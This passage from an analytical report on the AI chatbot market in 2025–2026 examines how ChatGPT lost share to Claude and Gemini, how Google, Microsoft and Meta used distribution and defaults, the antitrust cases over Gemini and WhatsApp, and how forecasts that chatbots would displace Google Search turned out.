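Even if every visit ChatGPT lost had gone to Claude, those visits would explain only a little over half of Claude's gain. Some surely went to Gemini or ChatGPT's own app. Sensor Tower's data, which include apps, show ChatGPT's worldwide audience growing between December and May.

The best direct evidence comes from people who had both ChatGPT and Claude. In the month after they downloaded Claude, ChatGPT users spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT, according to Apptopia's data in Big Technology, so most of their ChatGPT use continued. For someone who used ChatGPT for 23 minutes a day, the drop would be about three minutes. The same average would result if about one user in seven stopped using ChatGPT completely and the rest changed nothing.

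Many of Claude's new users also seem to have stayed with it. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website rose from 25 percent to 45 percent. Similarweb's data end in August, so the figure can only cover people who joined by February, which excludes most of those who came because of the dispute. The evidence that they stayed is less direct. Monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then held between 947 and 969 million from May to August. If most of the March arrivals had left, about as many new people would have had to replace them.

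According to the research firm YipitData, cited by NDTV Profit, Claude had fewer daily sessions in July and August, its American subscriber growth slowed and cancellations rose, while ChatGPT regained momentum after several product launches. Claude's American downloads had fallen to 3.26 million by September, less than half of the March peak but almost five times the January level. Even so, Claude narrowed the gap in paying customers. ChatGPT had eight times as many American subscribers as Claude in January and about three times as many by the October edition of the Andreessen Horowitz study.

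## How Google, Microsoft and Meta used their distribution

Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026 had to look for it, download it and open an account. Google, Microsoft and Meta can spare people that effort by adding an assistant to the phones, office programs and messaging apps that billions of people already use. Only Google clearly took a large part of OpenAI's audience, although all three should have done so if distribution mattered more than being early.

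### How an assistant reaches people who didn't look for it

In April 2025, a Google executive testified in court that Google was paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini on its phones. Microsoft also preinstalls Copilot on Windows 11 (Windows Latest, *Microsoft says MS 365 Copilot is now a daily habit*, 2026).

Making a service the default is a stronger form of distribution, because only one service can answer when someone holds down a phone's side button or types into a browser's address bar.

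*Bundling* adds the assistant to something the customer already pays for. In January 2025 Google stopped selling Gemini as an extra for Workspace, its office suite, and included it in the standard business plans at a slightly higher price. Companies can also encourage people to use an assistant inside a product they open for another reason. Meta added an "Ask" button to WhatsApp in the second half of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*. Most of these assistants cost nothing extra, so people can try one without deciding whether it is worth the money.

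A default works even on people who pay no attention to it. With the other methods, users still have to choose the assistant, though doing so is easier.

### What happened when researchers changed the default

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search, in the field experiment by Allcott and colleagues that also tested how people react to worse results. Before the experiment, 96 percent of the participants used Google for most of their searches. The researchers left a control group alone and treated the others in three ways:

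- They asked one group which search engine it wanted and helped people set it up. Only 1.2 percent of Google users chose Bing.
- They offered a second group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions. Of these people, 81 percent accepted.
- They paid a third group to use Bing for two weeks and then made everyone choose again. For $10, 58 percent of Google users switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the payments ended.

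People in the second group could have gone back to Google after two days without losing any money. Many never did.

| Time since the change | Bing's share among those who accepted |
|---|---|
| Start | 100% |
| One week | 66% |
| Two weeks | 60% |
| Two months | 46% |

In a survey at the end, 42 percent of the people still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to, and 38 percent said they preferred it. Of every 100 people who accepted the $10, about 19 stayed with Bing through inattention and about 17 because they liked it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive and that the effort of changing a setting hardly matters.

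Almost nobody chose Bing when asked, but many people were happy with it after trying it, so the default had partly worked as a free sample. Many people also had weak preferences to begin with. A payment of $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31 percent.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate other policies. Showing Chrome users a menu of search engines would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, to about half the market. But this would leave people worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would use a search engine they liked much less. If browsers started with Bing and showed the menu later, Google's share would fall by 15 points, with almost no loss to users.

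The study covered only desktop computers, and its participants were better educated and richer than the average American. The experiment put Bing in Google's place, so inattentive people used Bing without noticing. Adding a Gemini button to Chrome leaves ChatGPT where it was, so inattention should win fewer users for an assistant than for a search engine. The free-sample effect should carry over better, but it helps only if the product is better than people expected.

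### Gemini in Google's own products

Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024 and let Android users choose it in place of Google Assistant. It put AI-written summaries at the top of search results that May, and in September 2025 it opened Gemini in Chrome to desktop users in the United States.

For a long time, Google's distribution did little for Gemini. In February 2025, a year after it arrived on Android, Gemini had 5.7 percent of visits to chatbot websites. By February 2026 it had 24.4 percent, according to Similarweb data reported by The Decoder. In October, the Associated Press (2026) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling the Gemini app the fastest-growing product in Google's history.

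These web figures probably understate the effect of distribution, because they don't count people who open Gemini with a phone's side button or read AI summaries in Google Search.

### The agreement to rebuild Siri

On 12 January 2026 Google gained a place on its main competitor's phones when Apple agreed to build the next generation of its own models on Gemini, under a multi-year contract. Apple had first shown a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, in 2024 but failed to deliver it on time. The two companies said Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" (Duffy, 2026, *Apple teams up with Google Gemini for AI-powered Siri*). MacRumors expected the new Siri that March or April (*Google Says Gemini Partnership With Apple Will Go Beyond Siri Revamp*, 2026). In June Apple presented "Siri AI" as part of iOS 27, its next iPhone system, and its software chief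 explained the work with Google to reporters (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*).

Apple had also considered OpenAI and Anthropic for the new Siri. Search Engine Journal's *Apple Selects Google's Gemini For New AI-Powered Siri* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple preferred Google to Anthropic largely because of the financial terms, so the quality of the models may not have decided the choice. Google is profitable enough to sell a model cheaply.

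Apple says Siri handles 1.5 billion requests a day on more than two billion devices. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in late 2025, though many Siri requests are for timers and phone calls. Siri's wide use helps Google less than it might, because the models run on Apple's devices and servers under Apple's name, so people who like the new Siri have no particular reason to open the Gemini app. Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year, which neither company has confirmed. Alphabet's revenue is running at about half a trillion dollars a year, so this would add 0.2 percent. Google itself pays far more for its place in search, about $26 billion a year according to court findings cited by Allcott and colleagues.

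The agreement mainly kept other companies out of the central position on the iPhone. OpenAI could have held that position, but it now has a smaller role there.

### Copilot in Windows and Office

Microsoft started earliest of the three. It opened a free chat mode for Bing to the public in February 2023, before Google released Bard. The chat mode ran on GPT-4 several weeks before OpenAI offered the model to ChatGPT subscribers. Despite Microsoft's early launch, the best model and Windows, Copilot, the successor to Bing's chat mode, had only 1.1 percent of visits to chatbot websites in February 2026, compared with 24.4 percent for Google's Gemini.

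Copilot has done better with businesses, which buy it as an add-on to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. In January 2026, 15 million of 450 million business customers had a paid seat, according to Jacobs's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*. The later totals come from The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is "more about getting intense users"* and Daily Sabah's *Microsoft tops earnings estimates as Azure, AI drive growth*. The table assumes that the number of business customers stayed the same.

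| Month in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Share of business customers |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April | over 20 million | 4.4% |
| July | over 30 million | 6.7% |

The number of Copilot seats doubled in six months. At the original list price of $30 a month per seat, Copilot would bring in $10.8 billion a year, although large customers get discounts. But after almost three years on sale, about 14 in 15 of Microsoft's business customers still don't have it, even though they all already use the programs it works in.

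The number of Copilot seats an employer buys also doesn't show how much its staff use them. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the drug company Amgen had bought Copilot for 20,000 employees, but that a year later many of them had come to prefer ChatGPT. The consulting firm Bain had given ChatGPT to about 16,000 people, most of whom used it regularly, while about 2,000 used Copilot, mainly in Excel. Two large firms found by a journalist are not a random sample, and Copilot has changed a great deal since. But they suggest that employees use Copilot for tasks involving Microsoft documents and other tools for general questions.

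Microsoft's own statistics can't settle this. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April that weekly use of Copilot had reached the level of Outlook. Copilot had 20 million paying users, so he can only have been comparing how often each user opens it. In October he said daily users had grown nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*, but the article gives no total. Microsoft's last published total for Copilot, as of January, was 100 million monthly users across its business and consumer versions.

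### Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram

Meta's apps reach more people than Windows does, and Meta AI is available free in their search bars and chat lists. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. Google didn't claim as many for Gemini until more than a year later.

A count of a billion users is hard to interpret when the assistant is inside the search bar of a messaging app, because someone who looks for an old message and taps a suggested question may count as a user without having wanted an assistant. Surveys avoid this problem by asking people what they use. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2025, 59 percent of American teenagers said they used ChatGPT, 23 percent Gemini, 20 percent Meta AI and 14 percent Copilot.

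By that measure Meta AI was close to Gemini and far behind ChatGPT. A survey of teenagers favours Meta, which owns Instagram, but a fifth of them is still a substantial audience. Copilot also did better in the survey than in website visits, with more than half as many teenage users as Gemini but only about a twentieth as many visits. Preinstallation and prompts seem to attract occasional users but do much less to make people return.

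Meta also has an agent, Muse. In October, Nadella listed it alongside Codex and Claude Code as an agent adopting Microsoft's security controls for Windows. That shows where Muse will run, but not how many people use it.

### Why Google gained more than Microsoft

Part of the difference arises because Microsoft's best-known figure counts paid seats, while Google's includes anyone who opened a free app during the month. But website visits are a fair comparison, and Gemini had 22 times as many as Copilot.

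Phones probably explain much of Google's advantage over Microsoft. About nine-tenths of ChatGPT's measured activity is in its app. Google owns the operating system on most of the world's phones, while Microsoft stopped making one years ago. Google Assistant had also accustomed Android users to asking their phones questions, a habit Gemini could take over, whereas few people had ever talked to Windows.

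People also had little reason to choose Copilot over ChatGPT. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models for most of its history, so people who tried it got much the same answers in a less familiar product. The free-sample effect depends on pleasantly surprising people, which was harder for Copilot because its users had often tried ChatGPT first. Google had its own model, which disappointed people at first but later became very good. People who remembered Bard would have expected little, so the improved model could surprise them.

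Price also matters, at least in offices. Google included Gemini in Workspace, so nobody had to approve a purchase, whereas companies have to budget for each Copilot seat. Charging per seat may have earned Microsoft more money but led fewer people to learn to use Copilot.

These explanations are hard to weigh against each other because Google had all the advantages at once. The order in which it got them is more informative.

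### The image tool, Gemini 3 and "code red"

By the summer of 2025, Google had Gemini on Android and in Workspace. It had also had the top model on Epoch AI's index for 16 days that spring, but ChatGPT's share of web visits hardly moved. On 26 August, Google released an image editor that became widely known by its nickname, Nano Banana. People could upload a photo, describe a change and get back a picture in which the faces still looked right. They shared the results widely, and in September Gemini reached the top of the American iPhone download chart. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

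| Date | Event | ChatGPT's share of web visits |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2025 | Gemini already on Android and in Workspace | 78–79% |
| 26 August 2025 | Google releases its image tool | about 78% |
| October 2025 | – | 73.1% |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | – |
| Early December 2025 | Altman declares a "code red" | – |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | – |
| January 2026 | – | 64.5% |
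| February 2026 | – | 61.7% |

ChatGPT lost about 2.5 points a month between August and October, before Gemini 3 was released, and about 2.9 points a month from October to January. The difference is too small to mean much, given how much these estimates vary between publishers. Gemini 3 didn't start the decline, though it may have kept it going.

Distribution didn't start Gemini's growth in August either, since Google had most of its placements long before then. The iPhone chart is the clearest sign, because Google doesn't control what comes with an iPhone, so the people who downloaded Gemini there had gone looking for it. In August, Gemini gained image editing features that people wanted and had not seen elsewhere. Epoch AI's index doesn't measure image editing, so a table of the best models would not have shown this change.

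Distribution then probably increased the gains. Android owners who heard about the image tool might already have had it on their phones, with a Google account signed in. Anthropic had the best-scoring model for 84 days in 2024 but no comparable distribution, and its consumer audience stayed small.

OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 in early December, when Altman told employees in a memo that the company was in a "code red", the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years before. According to press reports, he wanted them to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to put off advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks and had the top model again. It introduced its first advertisements in February.

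ChatGPT's web share kept falling until May 2026, even after OpenAI regained the technical lead. Habits that people formed with Gemini in the autumn may have lasted, although by spring Claude was taking much of the share ChatGPT was losing. Gemini's web traffic also fell between May and September, even though it kept all its placements. Distribution gives people a reason to try a chatbot, but it evidently isn't enough to keep them using it.

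### OpenAI's search for distribution of its own

OpenAI has sought similar distribution through other companies since 2024. That June, Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, and the feature reached iPhones in December. Neither company was reported to be paying the other. By default, Siri asked permission before sending anything to ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a far weaker position than being the assistant that answers first. Any effect on ChatGPT's audience is hard to see because that audience was already growing quickly. When Apple chose Google in 2026, it told CNBC that it was not changing its agreement with OpenAI, according to Search Engine Journal. An iPhone can therefore now use both companies' models, with Google's as the foundation and OpenAI's as an extra.

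Governments and phone companies offer another route to users. Estonia agreed in February 2025 to give ChatGPT to its secondary schools, beginning with about 20,000 pupils. In India, OpenAI announced in late October 2025 that it would give away a year of its cheapest paid plan without going through a phone company. A few days later, Google joined with Jio, the country's largest mobile network, to give Jio customers 18 months of its paid Gemini plan. Estonia's schools add very few people to ChatGPT's audience, and OpenAI's offer in India shows that it could reach people without a partner if it was willing to give up revenue.

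OpenAI has also tried to control the software and devices through which people use an assistant. It released a web browser, Atlas, in October 2025, at first only for Macs. In May 2025 it agreed to buy a hardware company founded by Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone, for about $6.5 billion. OpenAI told a court in February 2026 that the first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027.

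Almost all of ChatGPT's users therefore came because they had heard of it. This is the best evidence in the comparison that being early helped OpenAI, since Google needed Android, Chrome, Search and a hit product to get about half as many users. It also leaves OpenAI exposed, because the companies that own the phones and messaging apps can change their terms.

### What American courts let Google do

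Antitrust law limits how Google can use its distribution to promote Gemini. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of December 2025 restates that it did so through exclusive distribution agreements. Nobody had accused Google of monopolising AI assistants, but Mehta's remedies of September 2025 cover Gemini as well as search because he wanted to prevent Google from repeating the method with a new product.

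Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app for six years, according to MediaPost's *Google Barred From Exclusive Distribution, Must Share Data*. It also can't forbid a partner to distribute a rival assistant at the same time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. The final judgment, which the department published, also bans certain kinds of tying, such as paying a phone maker for installing Gemini only if it installs Chrome too. Any agreement in which payment depends on placing these products must end within a year.

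Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android and let it keep paying for defaults. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the limits on contracts will do little because no rival can outbid Google, which the judge accepted. Sharma points out that Apple signed its Siri agreement with Google shortly after the final judgment. The one-year limit presumably doesn't apply to that agreement, since Apple is paying Google for a model and isn't distributing the Gemini app.

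Sharma is probably right about defaults in search. The ban on exclusivity may matter more with assistants, because an iPhone or a Samsung phone can hold several of them and OpenAI mostly needs to avoid being shut out. Small companies are in a worse position, because people have to know about an assistant before they can choose it.

The AI market also affected the remedies. Mehta found no evidence that Google's search data had made Gemini's answers better than its rivals', and he described the market as highly competitive, in passages quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. He wrote this a week after Google released the image tool. Six months later, Gemini's growth might have made a judge more worried about distribution, though Mehta's point about quality would still have been reasonable.

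Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and offer them *syndication*, which lets another company show Google's results in its own service. Both remedies could help an assistant that needs current information from the web. They took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May Google did not yet have to hand over any data because a technical committee was still working out the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In its appeal, Google asks the court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to exclude companies like OpenAI, which it says are succeeding "without any need to free-ride on Google's success".

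The government has also appealed, and wants the appeals court to end the payments to Apple and others that Mehta allowed, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the technical committee told Mehta in November that AI companies could receive syndicated results without being able to use them for "grounding". Grounding means giving search results to a model so that it can base its answer on them. If Mehta adopts that restriction, ChatGPT could display Google's links but not write answers from them, which would remove most of the results' value to an assistant.

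The appeals court has not ruled. It will hear arguments in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta went further than Google by shutting competing assistants out of WhatsApp. Businesses use a WhatsApp API to message customers, and OpenAI and others had used it to let people message their assistants like any other contact. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose assistants other than its own, which took full effect on 15 January 2026. OpenAI stood to lose about 50 million ChatGPT users on WhatsApp, according to Kirkwood's *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (2026).

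Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused a dominant position by giving Meta AI a prominent place in WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case in November and in December ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while the investigation continued (Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025)). Meta then exempted users in Italy, and in Brazil, where the authorities had also objected.

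The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case in December. In March 2026, Meta let competitors back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission concluded in April that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban, and extended its case to Italy (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*). On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

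The legal argument depends on whether a dominant company has previously let rivals use its service. According to Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*, a company that has never done so usually has to let them in only if they can't compete without the service. A company that let rivals in and then shut them out, as Meta did, is easier to challenge. The Commission considers Meta dominant in messaging because of strong network effects, which chat assistants lack. It is concerned that Meta could use WhatsApp's advantage to win the chat assistant market, where Meta AI has no such advantage.

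Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that their chatbots strained its systems. The Commission rejected both points in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta's first point is somewhat persuasive for OpenAI, though. Even if all 50 million of those people used ChatGPT every week, they made up only about 6 percent of its audience in late 2025. A new company without a famous app would find it much harder to replace those users.

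The order lasts for up to three years or until the Commission decides the case. Meta has called it overreach and says it will appeal, according to Engadget's *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said she hopes to reach a decision before the three years are up (European Commission, 2026).

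## Predictions that ChatGPT would displace Google Search

Google Search earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 percent more than a year earlier. Several well-known forecasts from ChatGPT's first 15 months implied that chatbots would have taken much of its business by then. Search was the largest existing market that ChatGPT threatened, so these forecasts test how much a head start in a new product helps a company compete in an established market. No forecast that gave a date for a steep decline has come true, but ChatGPT now answers many questions that people once typed into Google, and Google has rebuilt its results page around AI.

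### Forecasts from 2022 to 2024

Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, made the first of these forecasts the day after ChatGPT's launch. "Google may be only a year or two away from total disruption," he tweeted on 1 December 2022 (Hearing, 2023, *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*). He expected AI to eliminate the page of search results, where Google makes most of its money. Even if Google caught up technically, he thought, it couldn't fully deploy AI "without destroying the most valuable part of their business". He thought the winner might not be ChatGPT, and the article's headline left out his "may".

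Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search when he introduced the new Bing in February 2023, and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance," according to Fortune (2023). In an interview published by TechCentral, he called the launch "the first day of a new race". He did not specify a market share or a date in these remarks.

Microsoft's finance executives were more specific with investors, but they didn't set a target either. In the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), they put the digital advertising market at more than $500 billion a year and search's share at about 40 percent, or $200 billion, so each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion to Microsoft. They expected the gains to come "gradually", starting on Windows computers.

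At an event in May 2023, Bill Gates said that the big prize was a personal agent, a program that would read your messages and handle tasks for you, "because you will never go to a search site again", Fortune (2023) reported. He didn't say when this would happen. Goldman Sachs, which co-hosted the event, reported that Gates saw a 50–50 chance that a start-up would build the agent instead of a large company.

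Gartner (2024), a firm that advises companies on technology, made the most precise forecast. On 19 February 2024 it predicted that by 2026 "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" because of chatbots and other virtual agents. The announcement didn't give a starting year. If Gartner meant the two years from early 2024, search volume would have had to fall by about 13 percent a year.

### The sceptics and the betting markets

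Some people doubted these forecasts from the start. *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, a letter written soon after Google's "code red", argued that language models could transform search but faced several hurdles. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, argued that ChatGPT would not kill Google. After Gartner's announcement, Search Engine Land wrote that a prediction "is just a guess". Kantrowitz (2024), in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?*, wrote that the number seemed aggressive because Bing had gained very little despite a year of enormous publicity.

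Search marketers were less sure that Google would keep its position. Only 20 percent of respondents to a poll in Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024) expected search volume to stay the same, though many of the others may have expected a much smaller change than Gartner did.

By October 2023 Nadella had become sceptical himself. Testifying in the American antitrust case against Google, he denied that AI had dramatically changed Bing's market share (Naishadham, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*, 2023). He put his earlier claims down to "exuberance" and spoke of perhaps turning a 3 percent share into 3.5 percent (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*, 2023). Nadella had a reason to play down Bing's chances in court, because Microsoft stood to gain if the judge thought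 Google was impossible to dislodge, but his new estimate was about right.

Users of forecasting websites, where people put probabilities on questions with written rules, were also cautious. In Metaculus' *What will be the search engine market share of Bing* (2023), the median forecast among 74 people was 3.17 percent for December 2023, and they put the chance of a share above 10 percent at 0.2 percent. The actual share was 3.37 percent. The question stayed open until the end of the year, so the forecasters could see that Bing had not gained much market share before they gave their final answers.

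About 1,400 forecasters answered a later question, *Will Google's search market share drop below 85% in 2025?* (RyanBeck, 2025), and in November 2025 they put the chance at 1 percent. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 41 percent chance that a single chatbot would pass Google's monthly search volume by the end of 2030 (*Will an AI chatbot overtake Google as the most used search engine*). That market had only eight traders, so its estimate is little better than a small group's opinion.

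Some questions were too loosely written to be useful. Manifold's *Will a company replace Google's dominant market position by 2028?* stood at 25 percent. A loss of dominance in search, website visits, advertising, video or maps would count, but the question didn't define dominance. One participant thought it meant Google's stock market value.

### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Made | Due | What would make it true | Outcome |
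|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total disruption of Google (Buchheit) | December 2022 | December 2024 | AI replaces the results page, and Google loses much of its search business | Wrong about the date |
| Google can't fully deploy AI without destroying its main business (Buchheit) | December 2022 | None | Search revenue falls as AI answers spread | Too vague to score; revenue still growing |
| Bing takes search share from Google (Nadella) | February 2023 | None | A large and lasting rise in Bing's share | Too vague to score; a small gain by the end of 2024 |
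| Bing has about 3.2% of searches (74 forecasters) | 2023 | December 2023 | A share close to 3.2% | Right, at 3.37% |
| A personal agent ends visits to search sites (Gates) | May 2023 | None | Most people stop using search sites | Too vague to score; hasn't happened |
| Traditional search volume falls by 25% | February 2024 | 2026 | A quarter fewer searches than in early 2024 | Almost certainly wrong |
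| A chatbot passes Google in monthly searches (41% chance) | May 2026 | End of 2030 | One chatbot handles more searches than Google | Not due yet |

The forecasts with a date and a number are the easiest to check and, apart from Gartner's, the least known. Nadella's and Gates's remarks spread much further, but almost no result could have proved them wrong.

### Google's share, searches and revenue

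Marketplace (2025) reported that Google had about 90 percent of the worldwide search market both before ChatGPT's launch and more than two years later. These shares usually come from Statcounter. Google's share slipped slightly below 90 percent in each of the last three months of 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's search market share drops below 90% for first time since 2015*. Statcounter had shown a much larger drop in April 2024, but this was an error, which it corrected.

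Bing's share rose from 3.37 percent in December 2023 to 3.97 percent in December 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Search Engine Market Share Data Over The Year* (2025). If share of searches equalled share of advertising, those 0.6 points would be worth about $1.2 billion a year, based on Microsoft's estimate of the value of each point. That would be a reasonable return for Microsoft but a very small amount for Google.

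Microsoft expected to gain first on Windows computers, and Bing has done better there. According to figures cited by Henley Business School, Google's share of desktop searches fell from 88 percent in 2015 to 79 percent in 2025, while Bing's rose from 4.5 to 12 percent. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so AI can have caused only part of the change.

Statcounter compares search engines only with one another. If everyone halved their use of both Google and Bing and asked ChatGPT instead, Google's share would still be 90 percent. The figures are good evidence against Nadella's hopes for Bing but provide very little evidence about Buchheit's forecast, since testing it requires a count of searches.

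Search Engine Journal reported that Similarweb estimated traffic to traditional search sites in early 2026 was 1 to 3 percent lower than a year earlier. That is far less than the 13 percent annual fall that Gartner's forecast required. By then, Gartner had become more cautious. Gartner (2026) surveyed 377 American consumers and found that only about a third considered chatbots as effective as search engines for learning something new. It concluded that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels".

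Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the past five years. He didn't give the growth rate, and Google's last published total, more than five trillion searches a year, dates from early 2025. Some of the growth may come from the follow-up questions people ask when they chat with Google's AI Mode. If each one counts as a search, the total would rise even if people needed no more information than before.

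Google's search revenue is harder to inflate and has kept growing, though more slowly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026), growth in search revenue fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Google blamed exchange rates most, and also cited weaker advertising by some Asian retailers, the end of the football World Cup and lower earnings from AI Mode.

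### How many searches go to ChatGPT

The first strong sign that chatbots were taking searches from Google came in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that searches in Safari, the iPhone's browser, had fallen the month before for the first time in more than 20 years. "If you ask what's happening, it's because people are using ChatGPT," he said, as Fortune (2025) reported.

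Cue was describing one month in one browser, and his figure would miss searches that iPhone owners made in Google's own app. He also had a financial interest in the case. Google reportedly paid Apple $20 billion a year for its place in Safari, and the court was deciding whether to stop such payments. A judge who believed that ChatGPT was already weakening Google would have less reason to stop them. The fall may still have been real, but it is weak evidence about Google's searches as a whole.

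In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that ChatGPT received about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google. OpenAI counts a question as a search if it leads ChatGPT to use the web, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*. Fry didn't say which figure for Google he used, or which countries and period the comparison covered.

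Outside estimates are lower, mostly because they define a search differently. Patrick Stox of the marketing software company Ahrefs treated 65 percent of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts as questions that people might once have taken to Google. That makes about 1.6 billion a day, compared with Google's 13.7 billion. A study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming used a narrower category, information seeking, which made up 24 percent of ChatGPT conversations in July 2025, up from 14 percent a year earlier, Tech Digest reported. Rand Fishkin of the software company SparkToro made the lowest estimate, at most 37.5 million Google-like searches a day, according to NZ Herald's *Is ChatGPT really the new Google?*.

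| What counts as a ChatGPT search | Period | Size compared with Google's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Fishkin's estimate of Google-like questions | Mid-2025 | At most 0.3% |
| Requests for information (24% of use) | July 2025 | About 4% |
| Questions people might once have taken to Google (65% of prompts) | July 2025 | 12% |
| Every question that sends ChatGPT to the web | November 2026 | About 20% |

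The second row is a rough calculation that applies the study's share of conversations to the number of prompts. Even so, Fishkin's number looks far too low, because it would mean that only 1.5 percent of prompts resembled a Google search.

OpenAI's number may be too high. A fifth of 13.7 billion is about 2.7 billion a day, which is more than all the prompts ChatGPT received in late 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users have since increased by half, so it might now receive 3.75 billion prompts a day if each person uses it as much as before. Nearly three-quarters of those prompts would then have to trigger a web search, which seems unlikely because so many people use ChatGPT for writing and programming. Perhaps each person now sends many more prompts a day, or Fry may have used a smaller figure for Google.

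A question asked in ChatGPT isn't necessarily a search that Google lost. Datos, a company that records people's browsing, found that 95 percent of people who used AI services also used search engines, according to Advanced Web Ranking's *This Town Ain't Big Enough for the Both of Us*. That figure would include almost anyone who still used Google just for directions or shop opening times, so it shows only that few AI users had given up search completely.

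A study by Semrush, the marketing software company that owns Datos, is more informative because it followed the same people over time. MBI Deep Dives' *Beyond the "Search" Box* reports that among people who began using ChatGPT in January 2024, Google searches remained steady over 500 days. But without a similar group who never tried ChatGPT, the study can't show whether the ChatGPT users' searches would otherwise have grown.

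### The comparison Graphite withdrew

In its March 2026 study, Graphite also estimated that people used AI assistants 56 percent as much as search engines worldwide and 34 percent as much in the United States. Counting only prompts that asked for information or advice lowered these figures to 28 and 17 percent. Graphite put Google's share of all search-like activity at 71 percent, down from 89 percent in 2023, and expected AI use to pass search "in the near future". The report spread quickly in the marketing press. Search Engine Land later added a note to its article *AI assistants now equal 56% of global search engine volume* saying that Fishkin had challenged the study's method.

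Graphite's comparison included phone apps in the counts for the assistants but only website visits in the counts for the search engines, because Graphite believed that few people used search apps. Apps supplied 83 percent of the assistants' total.

In November Graphite said this was probably wrong about Google's app on Android phones. Search Engine Journal reported that the app has an estimated 11.8 billion sessions a month in the United States. But people also open it to translate text, identify objects in photos or read news, and Graphite had no reliable way to separate those sessions from searches. It therefore dropped the comparison from its new edition, saying it could "no longer reliably compare" the two.

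In its American figures, 5.4 billion monthly AI sessions equal 34 percent of search visits, which implies about 15.9 billion search visits a month.

| Share of Google's Android app sessions that are searches | Total American search sessions | AI use compared with search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 billion | 34% |
| Half | 21.8 billion | 25% |
| All | 27.7 billion | 20% |

The correction could cut the American estimate by as much as two-fifths. These limits are only rough, because the app figure comes from a later edition than the others. Android is more common in much of the world than in the United States, so the worldwide figure of 56 percent may have been further off than the American one. Even if the lowest row is right, AI assistants would be a large part of how people use the internet.

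### Fewer clicks for websites

The change has affected websites more than it has affected Google. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that page views by people had fallen about 8 percent in a year and blamed generative AI and social media, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

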